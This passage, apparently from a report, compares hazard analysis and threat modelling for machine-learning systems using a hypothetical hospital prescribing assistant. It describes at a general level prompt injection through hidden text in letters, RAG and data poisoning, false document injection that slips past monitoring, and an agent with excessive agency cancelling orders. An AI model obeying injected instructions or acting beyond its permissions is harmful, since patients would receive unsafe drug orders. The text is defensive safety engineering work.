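- for the behaviour of a function: not executed, executed in improper conditions (such as with incorrect inputs), and timing
- for causes: the function itself, its inputs, calling behaviour, computing resources and links

The guidewords for behaviour are close to STPA's own types of unsafe control action, with all timing problems in one group. The changes to the diagram and to the prompts for causes matter more.

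Yu and colleagues tried the method on a digital key, which lets a driver lock and unlock a car from a smartphone. The phone, a cloud server and a door controller exchange data over cryptographically protected wireless links. The analysis also includes the user and the manufacturer. The losses considered are those of the car and its contents, and of the manufacturer's reputation. There are three vulnerabilities: the car fails to lock and nobody notices, it fails to lock or unlock and the user notices, or sensitive information leaks. The analysis covers only deliberate interference, so a safety analyst would have to add random hardware failures and development errors.

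For data transmission, for example, they identified three insecure behaviours. The data may not arrive, someone may read or tamper with it on the way, or it may take too long. They then used the prompts for causes to find four explanations for a delay: a modified algorithm, a larger input, computing resources already in use, and extra equipment on the link.

Yu and colleagues also analysed the key with STPA-Sec and compared the causal scenarios with those from STPA-DFSec. Every STPA-Sec scenario had a counterpart in STPA-DFSec, which also produced some that STPA-Sec missed, such as the one about computing resources. One STPA-DFSec scenario often matched several from STPA-Sec, because several control actions rely on the same function. STPA-DFSec therefore locates a problem in the system more precisely, while STPA-Sec shows in which use of the system the problem arises. They recommend STPA-DFSec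 when data is the main asset, and for people who design a system's technical structure.

The evidence for the extra scenarios is weak. The paper gives examples but no totals, and the same people carried out both analyses, knowing what their extension was supposed to find. They argue that this makes the results comparable, but admit that it may have influenced their analyses. In STPA's fourth step, analysts already work out why a sound command might fail to take effect. An overloaded computer is one possible reason, so the guideword may simply have reminded them of it.

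A threat catalogue can still supply useful reminders of this kind. The guideword "late" already covers the deviation that the entry "unbounded consumption" describes, but the entry can be reworded as a prompt for causes, "computing resources", which covers both a flood of hostile requests and a faulty script. A team would use these prompts only for deviations it had already judged dangerous, so they would take much less meeting time than a full catalogue.

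### HAZOP for systems that learn

When a trained model makes a mistake, the cause may be data collected a year earlier. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Ryan Conmy and colleagues, 2022) therefore applies HAZOP at three levels: the whole system, the development of the model, and the model's internal layers. The paper demonstrates the method, called HILLS, on an underwater robot that uses a camera and an object detector to find its dock.

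For the whole system, they mostly use the familiar guidewords. For instance, if the camera sends no data, the robot takes no action and may drift into an unsafe area. For development, they redefine "more" and "less" as amounts of data, and "part of" as an incomplete structure, definition or setting. They also add five guidewords: wrong, invalid, incomplete, incapable (some of the data cannot be labelled) and perturbed (an outside attacker interfered with the data).

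The guideword "perturbed" refers to the attacker, which the rewriting step above is supposed to prevent. In the HILLS tables it becomes the deviation "attacked", with data poisoning as the threat and contaminated input data as the cause. This does not specify how the data differ from what the developers intended. The row for human error is clearer because it gives a wrong label as the deviation and a less accurate model as the result. Poisoning can also produce wrong labels, so the analysts could have recorded one deviation with two causes and then considered whether checking the labels would help with both.

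The HILLS paper acknowledges that the choice of guidewords is subjective and that experts may use different words for the same cause. This is a practical problem because HILLS links findings at different levels partly by matching identical guidewords. The paper leaves a solution to future work.

### DeepSTPA

A year later, some of the same researchers surveyed 31 papers that apply STPA to systems with machine learning (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023, *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*). Only two of the papers model development as well as operation, and none breaks a component into smaller parts. The researchers propose an extension, DeepSTPA, which adds control loops for data preparation, training, evaluation and deployment, and for the layers inside a model. Developers are also controllers in these loops, and their decisions about data and training are control actions.

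The main example is an automatic emergency brake that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. In one unsafe control action, a developer designs an incomplete reward, for instance by forgetting a secondary goal, and the trained system later gives the wrong braking signal. In another, the developer chooses the wrong training settings. STPA of the car in operation would show only that the learned component doesn't give the correct signal. DeepSTPA traces the problem further, for example to a layer that extracts too little information from its input.

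The researchers keep STPA's four types, which they consider complete, and add "wrong", "invalid", "incomplete" and "perturbed" as subtypes of a control action that is hazardous when given. This is a sensible way to avoid the problem with "other than", because it keeps the broad category and lists a few reminders under it. However, "perturbed" has the same fault as in HILLS.

DeepSTPA's inventors compared it with STPA, using another group's published analysis of an emergency brake as the baseline. They rated DeepSTPA as comprehensive and STPA as partial in identifying hazards and causes, but they also rated DeepSTPA's cost and difficulty as high and STPA's as low. These ratings are the inventors' own judgement, and they gave no count of the hazards. DeepSTPA's larger diagram was also bound to lead to more findings.

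They also say that STPA can't identify the developers' errors without the added loops. That is true if the diagram covers only operation, but STPA allows diagrams that also cover development. Hong and colleagues argue that hazard analysis, with minor modifications, can anticipate harms from machine learning and guide the design of controls for both the model and the system around it. The survey is better evidence that analysts rarely include development in their diagrams than that STPA prevents them from doing so.

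The advice to include training and updates in the diagram is still sound, particularly for anyone who uses a threat catalogue, because poisoning often affects data before a model goes into service. If the diagram begins with a finished model, it shows no earlier data flow to apply a guideword to, so guidewords can't help the team find the poisoning. For the hospital assistant, the diagram should include the pharmacists who update the guideline library and the vendor who retrains the model.

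### Recent work with general guidewords

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* notes that analysts have only recently begun to apply STPA to frontier AI systems. Several studies from 2026 on machine learning, robots and cyber risks use general categories that do not come from a threat catalogue. *Assessing Cyber Risks in Hydropower Systems Through HAZOP and Bow-Tie Analysis* (2026), for example, applies standard HAZOP guidewords such as "no", "more", "reverse" and "other than" to the control of a spillway gate. These guidewords can describe deviations in sensor readings and control signals whether or not an attacker caused them.

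In *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026) analysed a robot whose two arms support patients during breast X-rays. They combined STPA with SHARD, a variant of HAZOP for computer systems. SHARD's five guidewords are omission, commission, early, late and value. The researchers adapted the definitions to robots, so that "value" includes excessive force as well as wrong data. Many of the hazards they found came from poor timing, premature actions and people or software misinterpreting the state of the system, rather than failed components.

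In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) sort the unsafe actions of a delivery drone into wrong magnitude, wrong timing, missing actions and actions in the wrong context. Wrong magnitude corresponds to the HAZOP guidewords "more" and "less". The drone's neural network does not divide neatly into control actions, so they split the mission into phases, such as avoiding obstacles and landing. They then look for causes by experiment, varying conditions such as sensor noise, delay, fog and wind. Some of these tests disturb the model's input much as an evasion attack would, but a search through levels of noise may miss the one input that an attacker would construct.

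### The risk of steering towards known attacks

Guidewords made for security have long been criticised. *Security Assessments of Safety Critical Systems Using HAZOPs* (Winther, Johnsen and Gran, 2001) adapted the HAZOP words to security attributes. Srivatanakul and colleagues found the result too restricted to bring out analysts' creativity, and they considered ordinary checklists too rigid to uncover new threats. Guidewords from a catalogue are open to the same criticism, since they come from attacks that somebody has already described. A team with "as command" on its list may check every letter for hidden instructions and pay little attention to the hazard of a doctor who has stopped reading the drafts.

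Rewriting catalogue entries as guidewords makes them general again, so they can also reveal hazards that involve no attacker. Suppose the guideline library contains a training exercise that ends "now prescribe amoxicillin for this patient". The assistant might retrieve the passage and carry out the instruction for a real patient. A team that applied "as command" to the library could well think of this hazard. Similarly, "only when" leads a team to consider untested groups of patients as well as backdoors.

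This reply is convincing for accidents that resemble attacks, but not for others. None of the six entries leads to "early" or to an action that stops too soon. A team that used only the derived words could therefore miss the kind of premature movement that Stefanakos and colleagues found. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* also singles out wrong timing and wrong duration as potentially hard to overcome where AI systems and their human controllers work at different speeds. The derived words should supplement the standard ones.

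A guideword as general as "other than" also omits details that the team may not know. For example, a doctor or pharmacist would not learn from it that a few faint marks can change what a model reads. Srivatanakul and colleagues criticise checklists but also warn against neglecting the experience that has gone into them.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) suggests that specialists may not need new guidewords. It applies STPA's four standard types of unsafe control action to a tool that uses a language model for hazard analysis. The hazards it finds include a tampered system description that steers the analysis, which is close to prompt injection. But people who build such tools probably know about prompt injection already, so their success is weak evidence that a team of doctors and pharmacists could do the same.

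A mixed team could go through the standard guidewords first, while people are fresh, and then try the two derived words on each flow. After the others have offered their own explanations for the dangerous deviations, someone who knows the catalogue can suggest attacks as possible causes.

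## STRIDE and asset-based threat modelling compared with catalogue lookup

In threat modelling, security engineers start from the system. They draw it, list its assets (the things that need protection) and the data that flows between them, and ask what could go wrong with each. In catalogue lookup, they start from the published entries and ask which ones apply to the system. A hazard analyst can use either method to find causes for the hazards in the log.

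The drawing is usually a data-flow diagram. According to Jedrzejewski and colleagues, these diagrams come in several styles, but all have four kinds of element: external entities, processes, data stores and data flows. The questions often come from STRIDE, which Microsoft developed in 1999, according to *Cyber Risk Propagation and Optimal Selection of Cybersecurity Controls*. Each of STRIDE's six threats violates one desirable property of a system. Tampering, for example, violates integrity.

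### STRIDE-AI

Mauri and Damiani (2022), in *Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE*, adapt STRIDE to machine learning. Their method, STRIDE-AI, covers a model's lifecycle from requirements through data collection, training, tuning and deployment to maintenance. They sort the lifecycle's assets into data, models, actors, processes, tools and artefacts, and examine 18 assets from the data, model and artefact groups. The data assets include raw data, labelled data and the model's own outputs. The model assets include its parameters and the learning algorithm, and the artefacts include the hardware design.

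To find out how each asset could fail, they use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), an engineering method that began in the military and spread to aerospace and other industries. It has four steps:

1. The people responsible for an asset list its functions.
2. Other staff note which of these functions depend on other assets.
3. They identify defects that could impair each function, with causes or effects.
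4. Security analysts match these failure modes to threats.

Validation data helps developers decide when to stop training. Mauri and Damiani point out that changing a single item in that data might make the model's error appear to rise and so end training too early.

They also provide questions for analysts, such as what could go wrong at an asset's interfaces and whether a failure could harm end users. A hazard analyst most needs an answer to the question about harm. However, their worked tables cover only functions and failure modes, because they set aside the study of consequences.

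The link between failure modes and STRIDE is a set of security properties, which Mauri and Damiani redefine for machine learning.

| Property | Meaning for machine learning | Threat |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | The model verifiably produced the output | Spoofing |
| Integrity | Unauthorised third parties cannot change or add to the information in the lifecycle | Tampering |
| Non-repudiation | Nobody can deny that the model produced the output | Repudiation |
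| Confidentiality | Using the model reveals only the input and the output | Information disclosure |
| Availability | The model computes useful outputs, clearly different from random noise | Denial of service |
| Authorisation | Only authorised parties can submit inputs and receive outputs | Elevation of privilege |

Labelled data, for instance, fails if someone deletes enough items, adds enough false ones or changes enough labels. These changes compromise the data's authenticity and integrity, so the threats are spoofing and tampering. The analyst then looks for known attacks of these kinds, such as backdoors.

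Mauri and Damiani define confidentiality more formally for training data. They compare a model F, trained on the data set, with a model F′, trained on the same data but with one entry e replaced by a random entry. The data set is confidential if someone who observes F can infer no more about e than someone who observes F′. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each new case the label of the most similar training example, fails this test because the training data is part of the model.

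Translating failures into STRIDE can leave out some that matter for safety. Integrity, as defined here, concerns changes by unauthorised people. A pharmacist who mistypes a methotrexate schedule has permission to edit the guideline, so the error does not violate integrity. The third step would identify the error, but the fourth has no obvious category for it. Mauri and Damiani classify defective requirements under denial of service, although they know of no direct attack on requirements.

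The final mapping also loses information about learned data indexes, which are models that predict where a record is stored. Mauri and Damiani give two failure modes for these indexes, disclosure of information about the data and poor performance, but the mapping lists only tampering. A hazard analyst who uses STRIDE-AI should therefore keep the full list of failure modes and treat the STRIDE category as an extra label.

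### The solar power example

Mauri and Damiani apply STRIDE-AI to a system that predicts equipment failures at solar power stations. Sensors at each site send readings to a data logger, which signs them. The energy company, Light-source, processes the readings and passes them to a separate platform that trains and runs the model. Light-source's staff use the predictions to plan maintenance.

An attacker could tamper with the training data by adding false readings or by changing the labels on genuine ones. The loggers' signatures protect against false readings but not against changed labels, because Light-source adds the labels after the loggers have signed the data. A general catalogue entry on data poisoning would not have revealed this gap, which results from the order in which one company signs and labels its data.

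Someone with remote access could switch the trained model from a GPU to a slower CPU, which would double the delay and make the predictions out of date. Mauri and Damiani call this tampering, but another analyst might call it denial of service, and in a HAZOP it would come under the guide word "late".

They score each threat with DREAD, which rates damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability from 1 to 10. The averages are 4.0 for spoofing the data, 4.4 for tampering with it and 5.2 for tampering with the model, all medium risk. They acknowledge that the ratings are subjective and suitable only for a quick first assessment. Averages are also a poor guide to safety. An attack that could kill someone would average only 2.8 if it scored 10 for damage and 1 for everything else.

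The analysis stops at wrong or late predictions. A safety analyst would also ask what happens if a failing part stays in service, since this might cause a fire or only waste some electricity. The example shows that people can apply the method to a real system, but Mauri and Damiani did not compare its results with a catalogue lookup.

### Microsoft's guidance

In *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies*, Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) add to Microsoft's ordinary threat modelling a set of questions for security engineers and data scientists to discuss together. These include how the team would know if someone had tampered with its data, and whether it could trace a problem to the point where it entered the data set. They also ask teams to identify anything their product could do that would harm a customer, online or physically.

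The second addition is a list of eleven threats, most of which have a severity rating and a parallel in conventional security. For instance, the parallel for a poisoned model in a public collection is an app store whose operator unknowingly hosts malware. The threats correspond to the eleven intentional failures in the list by Siva Kumar and colleagues. That list's six unintentional failures have no counterpart here, so the team has to find accidents through the questions, one of which is how it would notice wrong outputs that cause no error report.

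The severity ratings suit security better than safety. Marshall and colleagues rate an attack as critical if it makes the model give a wrong answer the attacker chose, but only as important if the wrong answer is random. For a hospital patient, however, a random wrong dose could be just as deadly as a chosen one.

Microsoft's newer guidance, *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems*, is closer to hazard analysis. It advises teams to start with assets instead of attacks, and counts users' safety and trust among the assets. It also advises them to model the system as it really operates, including how it retrieves information and assembles prompts, and to consider accidents, such as users relying too heavily on wrong outputs. Microsoft recommends setting priorities by impact alone and using likelihood to choose the response, such as human review for rare but severe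 failures. This avoids the problem with averages in DREAD, although Microsoft gives no results from teams that have tried the approach.

This approach still uses lists. Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling* first has teams identify their assets and map the real architecture. It then refers them to the 2019 guidance for applications that handle sensitive data, and to an OWASP list for agents that use tools.

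### Combining a system model with a list

ThreMoLIA, the earlier example of forward tracing, combines a data-flow diagram with the attacks in ATLAS and the OWASP list. Jedrzejewski and colleagues want their tool to draw on requirements, design documents and earlier threat models, and to regenerate the threat model whenever developers add a component. They also plan automatic tests that would give each threat model a "health score", but admit that there is no agreed benchmark for the quality of threat models, so it is unclear what a good score would mean. In their early trial, the user still had to tell ChatGPT whether to analyse the whole system or one component, and which list to follow, which are the decisions that most affect what an analysis finds.

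A catalogue can also be used at the end of threat modelling. In *Threat modeling agentic AI*, Schneider (2026) first traces attack paths through a system, then uses an OWASP crosswalk to choose controls.

Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025), in *FRAME*, use a profile of the system to decide which attacks on a fixed list apply. Someone who knows the system answers a questionnaire with a particular attacker in mind, such as an employee or a customer. Many of the answers become scores between 0 and 1 for the conditions that attacks depend on, such as access to the training data. The basic feasibility of an attack *a* is the product of the scores for its conditions:

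F(a) = Score(f₁) × Score(f₂) × … × Score(fₙ)

A single zero therefore rules the attack out. Further rules exclude some attacks whose product is not zero. For example, if users see only a model's decision, FRAME excludes attacks that need its confidence scores. In the hospital, someone who can only send letters never sees the drafts, so FRAME would rule out attacks that require feedback from the model. An employee who can see the drafts would need a separate profile.

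Shapira and colleagues tried FRAME on six applications:

- a model that scores product reviews
- a malware classifier for e-mail
- a system that steers traffic in a mobile network
- an image quality ranker
- a controller for satellite beams
- a product relevance classifier

Developers and researchers who worked with each system completed the questionnaire and then said whether they agreed with FRAME's five top-ranked attacks. Three specialists in adversarial machine learning discussed the results as a group and rated the framework's accuracy 9 out of 10 on average.

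These ratings show that the selected attacks seemed plausible to people who knew the systems or the field. They are much weaker evidence about whether FRAME missed any attacks, because the participants judged FRAME's list and nobody drew up an independent one for comparison. The specialists did notice that the questionnaire had no question about how many queries an attack needs, although monitoring might detect an attacker who sends thousands.

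### The hospital's retrieval store

The hospital assistant's retrieval store is a convenient test of both methods. Suppose pharmacists save treatment guidelines in a shared folder, and a program splits each document into short passages and indexes them. When the assistant drafts an order, it searches the index using details from the patient's notes, and the closest passages go to the model. The search software logs every query.

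An analyst who models the store would list the folder, the index, the queries, the log and the returned passages as assets, then use the STRIDE questions to find threats to them. Someone could pose as a pharmacist and upload a false guideline, or alter an existing one. If the folder keeps no record of who changed a file, the hospital may struggle to identify other guidelines the same person altered. The log contains patients' details, and the software supplier's staff may be able to read it. An overloaded index could delay the drafts.

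The FMEA questions also cover failures that don't involve an attacker. An analyst who asks how the index could fail might notice that the program can cut a passage in the wrong place, which could leave the methotrexate dose in one passage and "once a week" in the next. If the search returned only the first passage, the assistant might draft a daily order.

Lookup starts with a search of ATLAS for entries on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the technical name for this design. MITRE's *RAG Poisoning* describes attackers who plant false information or hidden instructions in the indexed data, sometimes so that a particular query always retrieves them. *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning* describes almost the same attack on material that an agent retrieves through a tool. In *Retrieval Content Crafting*, the attacker writes the content to influence the user, here the hospital doctor.

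MITRE's *False RAG Entry Injection* is less obvious. The attacker hides a false document inside a genuine one, and the model treats it as a separate search result. For example, a drug company's leaflet might include a paragraph laid out like a hospital guideline, with a daily schedule for methotrexate. A pharmacist who tried to delete the false guideline would find no such file. MITRE notes that the technique also gets past tools that monitor the data.

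Other entries concern what is in the store. MITRE's *RAG Credential Harvesting* describes how internal documents containing passwords can get into a store by accident. In the hospital, this might happen if someone in IT saved a set-up guide with a password in it to the shared folder. If the password opened the patient record system, the result could be H-3, unauthorised access to patient data. MITRE's *RAG Databases* describes attackers who prompt an AI service to retrieve an organisation's internal documents. This does little harm if the store holds only treatment guidelines. MITRE's *Gather RAG-Indexed Targets* covers only preparation for an attack.

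OWASP's LLM list also has an entry for such stores, ranked ninth in the 2026 edition according to SC Media. The previous version, *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*, covers poor access controls, leaks between groups of users who share a database, and conflicts between sources of knowledge. The entry on conflicts could prompt an analyst to check whether an old and a new guideline give different doses.

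The table compares the main findings, assuming the lookup covers only entries about retrieval. H-1 is an approved order that is unsafe for the patient, and H-2 is the lack of an approved order for an urgently needed drug.

| Finding | Modelling | Lookup | End of the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone alters a guideline | Yes | Yes | H-1 |
| Outsiders read documents they should not see | Yes | Yes | H-3 only if the store holds patient data or passwords |
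| A guideline contains hidden instructions to the model | Only if the analyst knows about prompt injection | Yes | H-1 |
| A genuine document contains a false guideline | Unlikely | Yes | H-1 |
| A stray document contains a password | Only if the analyst checks the folder's contents | Yes | H-3 |
| A passage leaves out how often to take the drug | Yes | No | H-1 |
| The search log exposes patients' details | Yes | No | H-3 |
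| Nobody can tell who changed a guideline | Yes | No | None directly, but H-1 may last longer |
| An overloaded index delays a draft | Yes | No | H-2 |

A wider search would reduce the difference. For instance, OWASP's entry on unbounded consumption could lead the analyst to the overloaded index, and its general entry on disclosure of sensitive information could lead to the log, if the analyst already knew that the log existed. The example is also invented, so the number of findings on each side does not show which method is better.

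### The limits of each method

Threat modelling makes findings easier to act on because it ties them to components. From the finding "The search log exposes patients' details", the hospital knows which file to protect and which supplier to call. After reading the catalogue entry on RAG poisoning, the team still has to work out who can write to the folder.

Modelling can also find attacks that are not in any catalogue, because its questions do not depend on anyone having reported an attack. The weakness in Light-source's labels is an example. However, STRIDE's categories are as broad as the guideword "other than". "Tampering" covers a false guideline inside a genuine leaflet, but the word would not help a pharmacist imagine one or understand why it is hard to delete. STRIDE-AI partly makes up for this by including examples of known attacks, which amount to a small catalogue. Mauri and Damiani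 criticise static taxonomies of attackers' actions, but they also advise analysts to keep updating the failure modes from the latest research.

The quality of a threat model depends on the system diagram. If the diagram omits the search log, nobody will ask who can read it. Microsoft reports that many teams find AI systems more likely to fail in the gaps between components than at their most obvious boundaries, and a tidy diagram can hide these gaps. The results also depend on the analyst, since two people may answer the same question differently. Experiments are needed to measure how much STRIDE helps analysts in practice.

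Lookup depends less on imagination. A hospital pharmacist with no security training could read the entry on false documents and ask whether the library is vulnerable. But checking every entry doesn't show that a team has found every hazard, because the catalogue may be incomplete. When Jedrzejewski and colleagues described ATLAS in 2025, it had 14 tactics, and the current file has 16. One of the newer ones is Lateral Movement, in which attackers move from one part of an AI environment to another. MITRE now names vector databases, a common kind of retrieval store, among the possible targets. Attackers could have used this tactic before MITRE added it in October 2025.

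STRIDE offers a different kind of coverage, since a team can show that it has asked all six questions about every element in its diagram. This does not guarantee complete answers either. Mauri and Damiani consider it infeasible to list every failure of a machine learning system at the first attempt.

It makes sense to model the retrieval store first and look up catalogue entries afterwards. The team then knows which components an entry might affect, and an entry that seems relevant but does not fit the diagram may reveal a mistake in the diagram. After reading the entry on passwords, for instance, the team would check what else is in the shared folder, and would add an arrow to the diagram if the IT department also saves files there.

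## Overlapping entries and double counting in the hazard log

A hospital team that models its retrieval store and then looks up catalogue entries will find some problems twice. Both methods reveal, for example, that someone could alter a guideline. If the team writes down each finding as it arrives, the hazard log will have two rows for one problem, and a third if the safety staff had already recorded it. Duplicates are likely because many catalogue entries overlap, and several in the OWASP LLM list describe ordinary malfunctions that a safety analyst would look for anyway.

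### Entries that need no attacker

ATLAS techniques always involve an attacker, and most descriptions begin with "Adversaries may". The OWASP LLM list also includes misinformation, which Infosecurity Magazine describes as output that "appears credible enough to influence" a person or a machine. According to the magazine, the causes include hallucinations (statements that a model makes up), ambiguous prompts and biased data. None of these requires an attacker, and the 2025 edition of the OWASP list notes that the failure of the inaccurate medical chatbot "did not require a malicious attacker".

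Excessive agency allows damaging actions "in response to unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated outputs from an LLM". Only the manipulated outputs need an attacker. The main causes are too many functions, too many permissions and too much autonomy, all of which the designers choose. If the hospital assistant could cancel orders as well as draft them, it might read "stop insulin on the morning of surgery" in a letter and cancel the insulin although the surgeon had postponed the operation. Without any attack, the patient would then have no order for an urgently needed drug, which is hazard H-2.

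Unbounded consumption means "excessive and uncontrolled inferences" (runs of the model). Only some of its effects require an attacker. Cloning the model is deliberate, but a faulty script can slow the service or increase the bill.

Even disclosure of sensitive information often starts with an accident. According to Infosecurity Magazine, users typically enter personal data by mistake, and the model later reveals it to someone else. Since a legitimate user can also cause a prompt injection, at least five of the ten entries can occur without malice. A hospital therefore can't leave the OWASP list to its security team and assume the safety team is working on different problems.

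### Hallucination in ATLAS and OWASP

ATLAS also covers hallucination, but as something an attacker can exploit. MITRE's *Discover LLM Hallucinations* describes attackers who ask a language model for software packages, web addresses or organisations, and note the ones that do not exist. In the next step, *Publish Hallucinated Entities*, they create one of these, for instance by registering a web address, and wait for a model to send a victim to it.

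In the hospital, the assistant might recommend an online dose calculator at an address it has made up. If nobody has registered the address, a doctor who follows the link gets an error message and looks elsewhere. If an attacker has registered it, the doctor may find a working calculator that gives wrong doses. The attacker doesn't need access to the hospital's assistant to learn the address, because MITRE notes that different models produce some of the same hallucinations.

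OWASP's 2025 entry on misinformation includes almost the same attack. Attackers find package names that coding assistants often invent, then publish malicious packages under those names for developers to install. The attack has two identifiers in ATLAS and one in the OWASP list. An analyst who gave each identifier its own row would record it three times.

The three entries describe different parts of one causal scenario. The search for hallucinations is preparation and changes nothing in the hospital. Registering the address is an attacker's action, and the assistant's false recommendation is a deviation. A draft with an invented dose and no link also counts as misinformation, but it belongs in another scenario because no attacker needs to prepare anything.

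### How one problem becomes two

An analyst can log the same scenario under several catalogue entries. The letter whose hidden text makes the assistant ignore a penicillin allergy is a prompt injection. The resulting draft is wrong but credible, so it is also misinformation. The 2026 entries make such repetition easy. Infosecurity Magazine describes prompt injection as a route to other harms, including disclosure of sensitive information, which has its own entry. Invicti reports that the prompt injection entry now also covers "agentic blast radius", roughly the damage that a manipulated agent can do. That damage depends largely on the agent's functions and permissions, which the entry on excessive agency covers.

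Two teams can also record the same failure separately. Suppose the model garbles a correct guideline and drafts a daily dose of methotrexate instead of a weekly one. The safety team finds this through STPA and records "draft gives wrong frequency". The security team, working through the OWASP list, records "misinformation in clinical drafts". The descriptions share only the word "draft", so a search of the two logs may not reveal the match. If the hospital's managers combine the logs, they will count the failure twice. Each team may also assume that the other will fix it.

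Finally, someone may enter a cause as a separate hazard, such as "H-4: Prompt injection alters a drug order". Any unsafe order that results from a prompt injection already falls under H-1, an approved order that is unsafe for the patient. The probability of H-1 therefore already includes any probability assigned to H-4.

### Adding overlapping probabilities

Double counting matters most when a team adds up its ratings. Corrupted data from a supplier fits two OWASP entries, supply chain and poisoning, because OWASP's 2025 edition says that supply chain weaknesses can affect the integrity of training data and models.

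Suppose the hospital buys dosing tables from a publisher and adds them to the guideline library. The numbers here are invented. Among 100,000 approved orders, 100 have a wrong dose because of something a supplier delivered, and the team files these under supply chain (A). In a separate count, 100 orders have a wrong dose because someone altered data, and these go under poisoning (B). Each entry gets a probability of 0.001 per order. But 80 orders appear in both counts, because someone altered the publisher's tables before delivery.

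The probability that an order has a wrong dose for at least one of these reasons is:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

= 0.001 + 0.001 − 0.0008 = 0.0012

This corresponds to 120 orders. Simply adding the two ratings gives 0.002, or 200 orders, which is two thirds too high.

Treating the entries as independent would hardly help, because the team would estimate the overlap by multiplying the two probabilities. That gives 0.000001, so the total would still be almost 0.002. The entries are far from independent, since they mostly describe the same orders.

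If the team doesn't know how much the two entries overlap, it can still give a range for the total. The total is at least the larger of the two ratings and at most their sum, so it lies between 0.001 and 0.002. The range widens as entries are added. For ten entries rated 0.001 each, it runs from 0.001 to 0.01.

Overstating a risk rather than understating it would be reasonable if the hospital had only one hazard, but with several it can put them in the wrong order for money and staff. Suppose H-2, the missing urgent order, is as harmful as H-1 and has a probability of 0.0015. H-2 should come first because the correct probability for H-1 is 0.0012, but the inflated figure of 0.002 puts H-1 ahead.

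Double counting can also hide the benefit of a safety measure. If the hospital checks the publisher's tables on delivery and catches every altered one, the 80 shared cases disappear and 40 wrong orders remain, a probability of 0.0004. A team that credits the check only to the supply chain entry would lower that rating to 0.0002 and leave poisoning at 0.001. Its log would show a total of 0.0012, three times the real risk. (Counting one barrier as two causes the opposite problem, since it makes the system look safer than it is.)

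Many teams rate risks with words such as "high" and "medium", which they can't add. They may still count the high risks in a log, and duplicate entries inflate that count too.

### When separate causes look like one

A team that tries hard to remove duplicates may merge causes that need different measures. Suppose it puts every wrong dose into one row called "misinformation". According to Infosecurity Magazine, OWASP's recommended measures include requiring outputs to rely on authoritative and current sources. This would help if the model had invented a dose, but not if someone had altered the dosing table, because a draft that quoted the altered table accurately would still meet the requirement.

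The invented web address raises the same difficulty. A program that tests links would catch an ordinary hallucination but accept an address that an attacker had registered.

Accidents and attacks also require different evidence to estimate their likelihood. The hospital can estimate how often the model garbles a guideline by checking a few thousand old drafts. Those drafts are little help in predicting how often someone will tamper with the tables next year, because an attacker may appear for the first time or change methods after a failed attempt.

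Catalogue entries are sometimes too broad to use as single rows in the hazard log. Invicti reports that OWASP's 2026 entry on poisoning now also covers the subversion of fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a task. In the hospital, the vendor would have to protect the fine-tuning, and the pharmacists would have to protect the guideline library. If the log had only one row for poisoning, the hospital could easily check one and forget the other.

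Two causes can share a scenario if the same measure would stop both and the same evidence would show how often they occur. Otherwise they should be separate scenarios, even if they have the same catalogue entry.

### What crosswalks show about overlap

A crosswalk matches the entries of one catalogue to those of another. An analyst can use it to spot duplicates and to find attacks that one of the catalogues lacks. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from the Japan AI Safety Institute, sorts attacks into eleven types by technical method and matches these to NIST and ATLAS.

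NIST's list contains a lot of repetition. Kiribuchi and colleagues match prompt injection to six of its entries and data poisoning to five. Model poisoning has three identifiers, depending on the kind of system and the attacker's goal. They also point out that NIST's "Indirect Prompt Injection" and "Misaligned Outputs" describe identical attacks with different objectives. An analyst who gave every NIST identifier its own row in the hazard log would therefore record the letter with hidden text at least twice.

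Repeating attacks in a catalogue lets a reader who is worried about privacy find all the attacks on privacy in one place, although it has been criticised as an obstacle for practitioners. The repetition becomes a problem only when someone counts each identifier as a separate attack.

The match to ATLAS is also many-to-many. For example, the technique for eroding a model's integrity appears under both data poisoning and evasion. Kiribuchi and colleagues also found five attacks that ATLAS did not show:

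- attribute inference, which works out an unknown detail about a person in the training data
- property inference, which works out a fact about the training data as a whole
- prompt stealing
- adversarial fine-tuning
- Rowhammer, which flips bits in a computer's memory by accessing neighbouring memory cells over and over

MITRE ATLAS has since closed at least part of one gap. Its current entry on jailbreaks (attempts to make a model ignore its safety rules) includes fine-tuning that makes a model refuse less often.

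The gaps also matter more for some systems than others. Attribute inference could not expose the hospital's patients through the model's training data, because the vendor did not train the model on their notes. Rowhammer could change the model's parameters and lead to a wrong dose, but so could an ordinary memory fault. An analyst working backward from the wrong dose might well ask about corrupted memory without having heard of Rowhammer.

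*Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) matches OWASP's 2025 list to the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), MITRE's catalogue of software weaknesses. It finds no CWE equivalent for misinformation, which it attributes to the way language models generate text rather than to a classic programming flaw. A team that relied on CWE alone would have no entry for one of the most likely causes of a wrong dose.

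They also assign CWE-200 (exposure of sensitive information) to two OWASP entries, one for disclosure of sensitive information and one for leakage of the system prompt (an application's standing instructions to its model). In the hospital, only the first would lead directly to H-3, the exposure of patient data. Two rows with the same CWE number therefore may not be duplicates.

Ogbanufe and Agrawal (2026), in *Governing AI Threats Through Adversarial Threat Frameworks*, compared the catalogues by classifying 52 ATLAS case studies using the OWASP LLM list. They found substantial but uneven agreement. Some OWASP categories rarely appeared in the ATLAS cases, and the OWASP list did not capture attackers' preparations. Some vulnerabilities were also specific to one modality, such as text or images. The first two gaps fit the catalogues' purposes. ATLAS collects attacks, so a chatbot that misinforms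 patients without an attacker's involvement is unlikely to become a case study. For the same reason, the 52 cases can't show how often each OWASP category occurs in practice.

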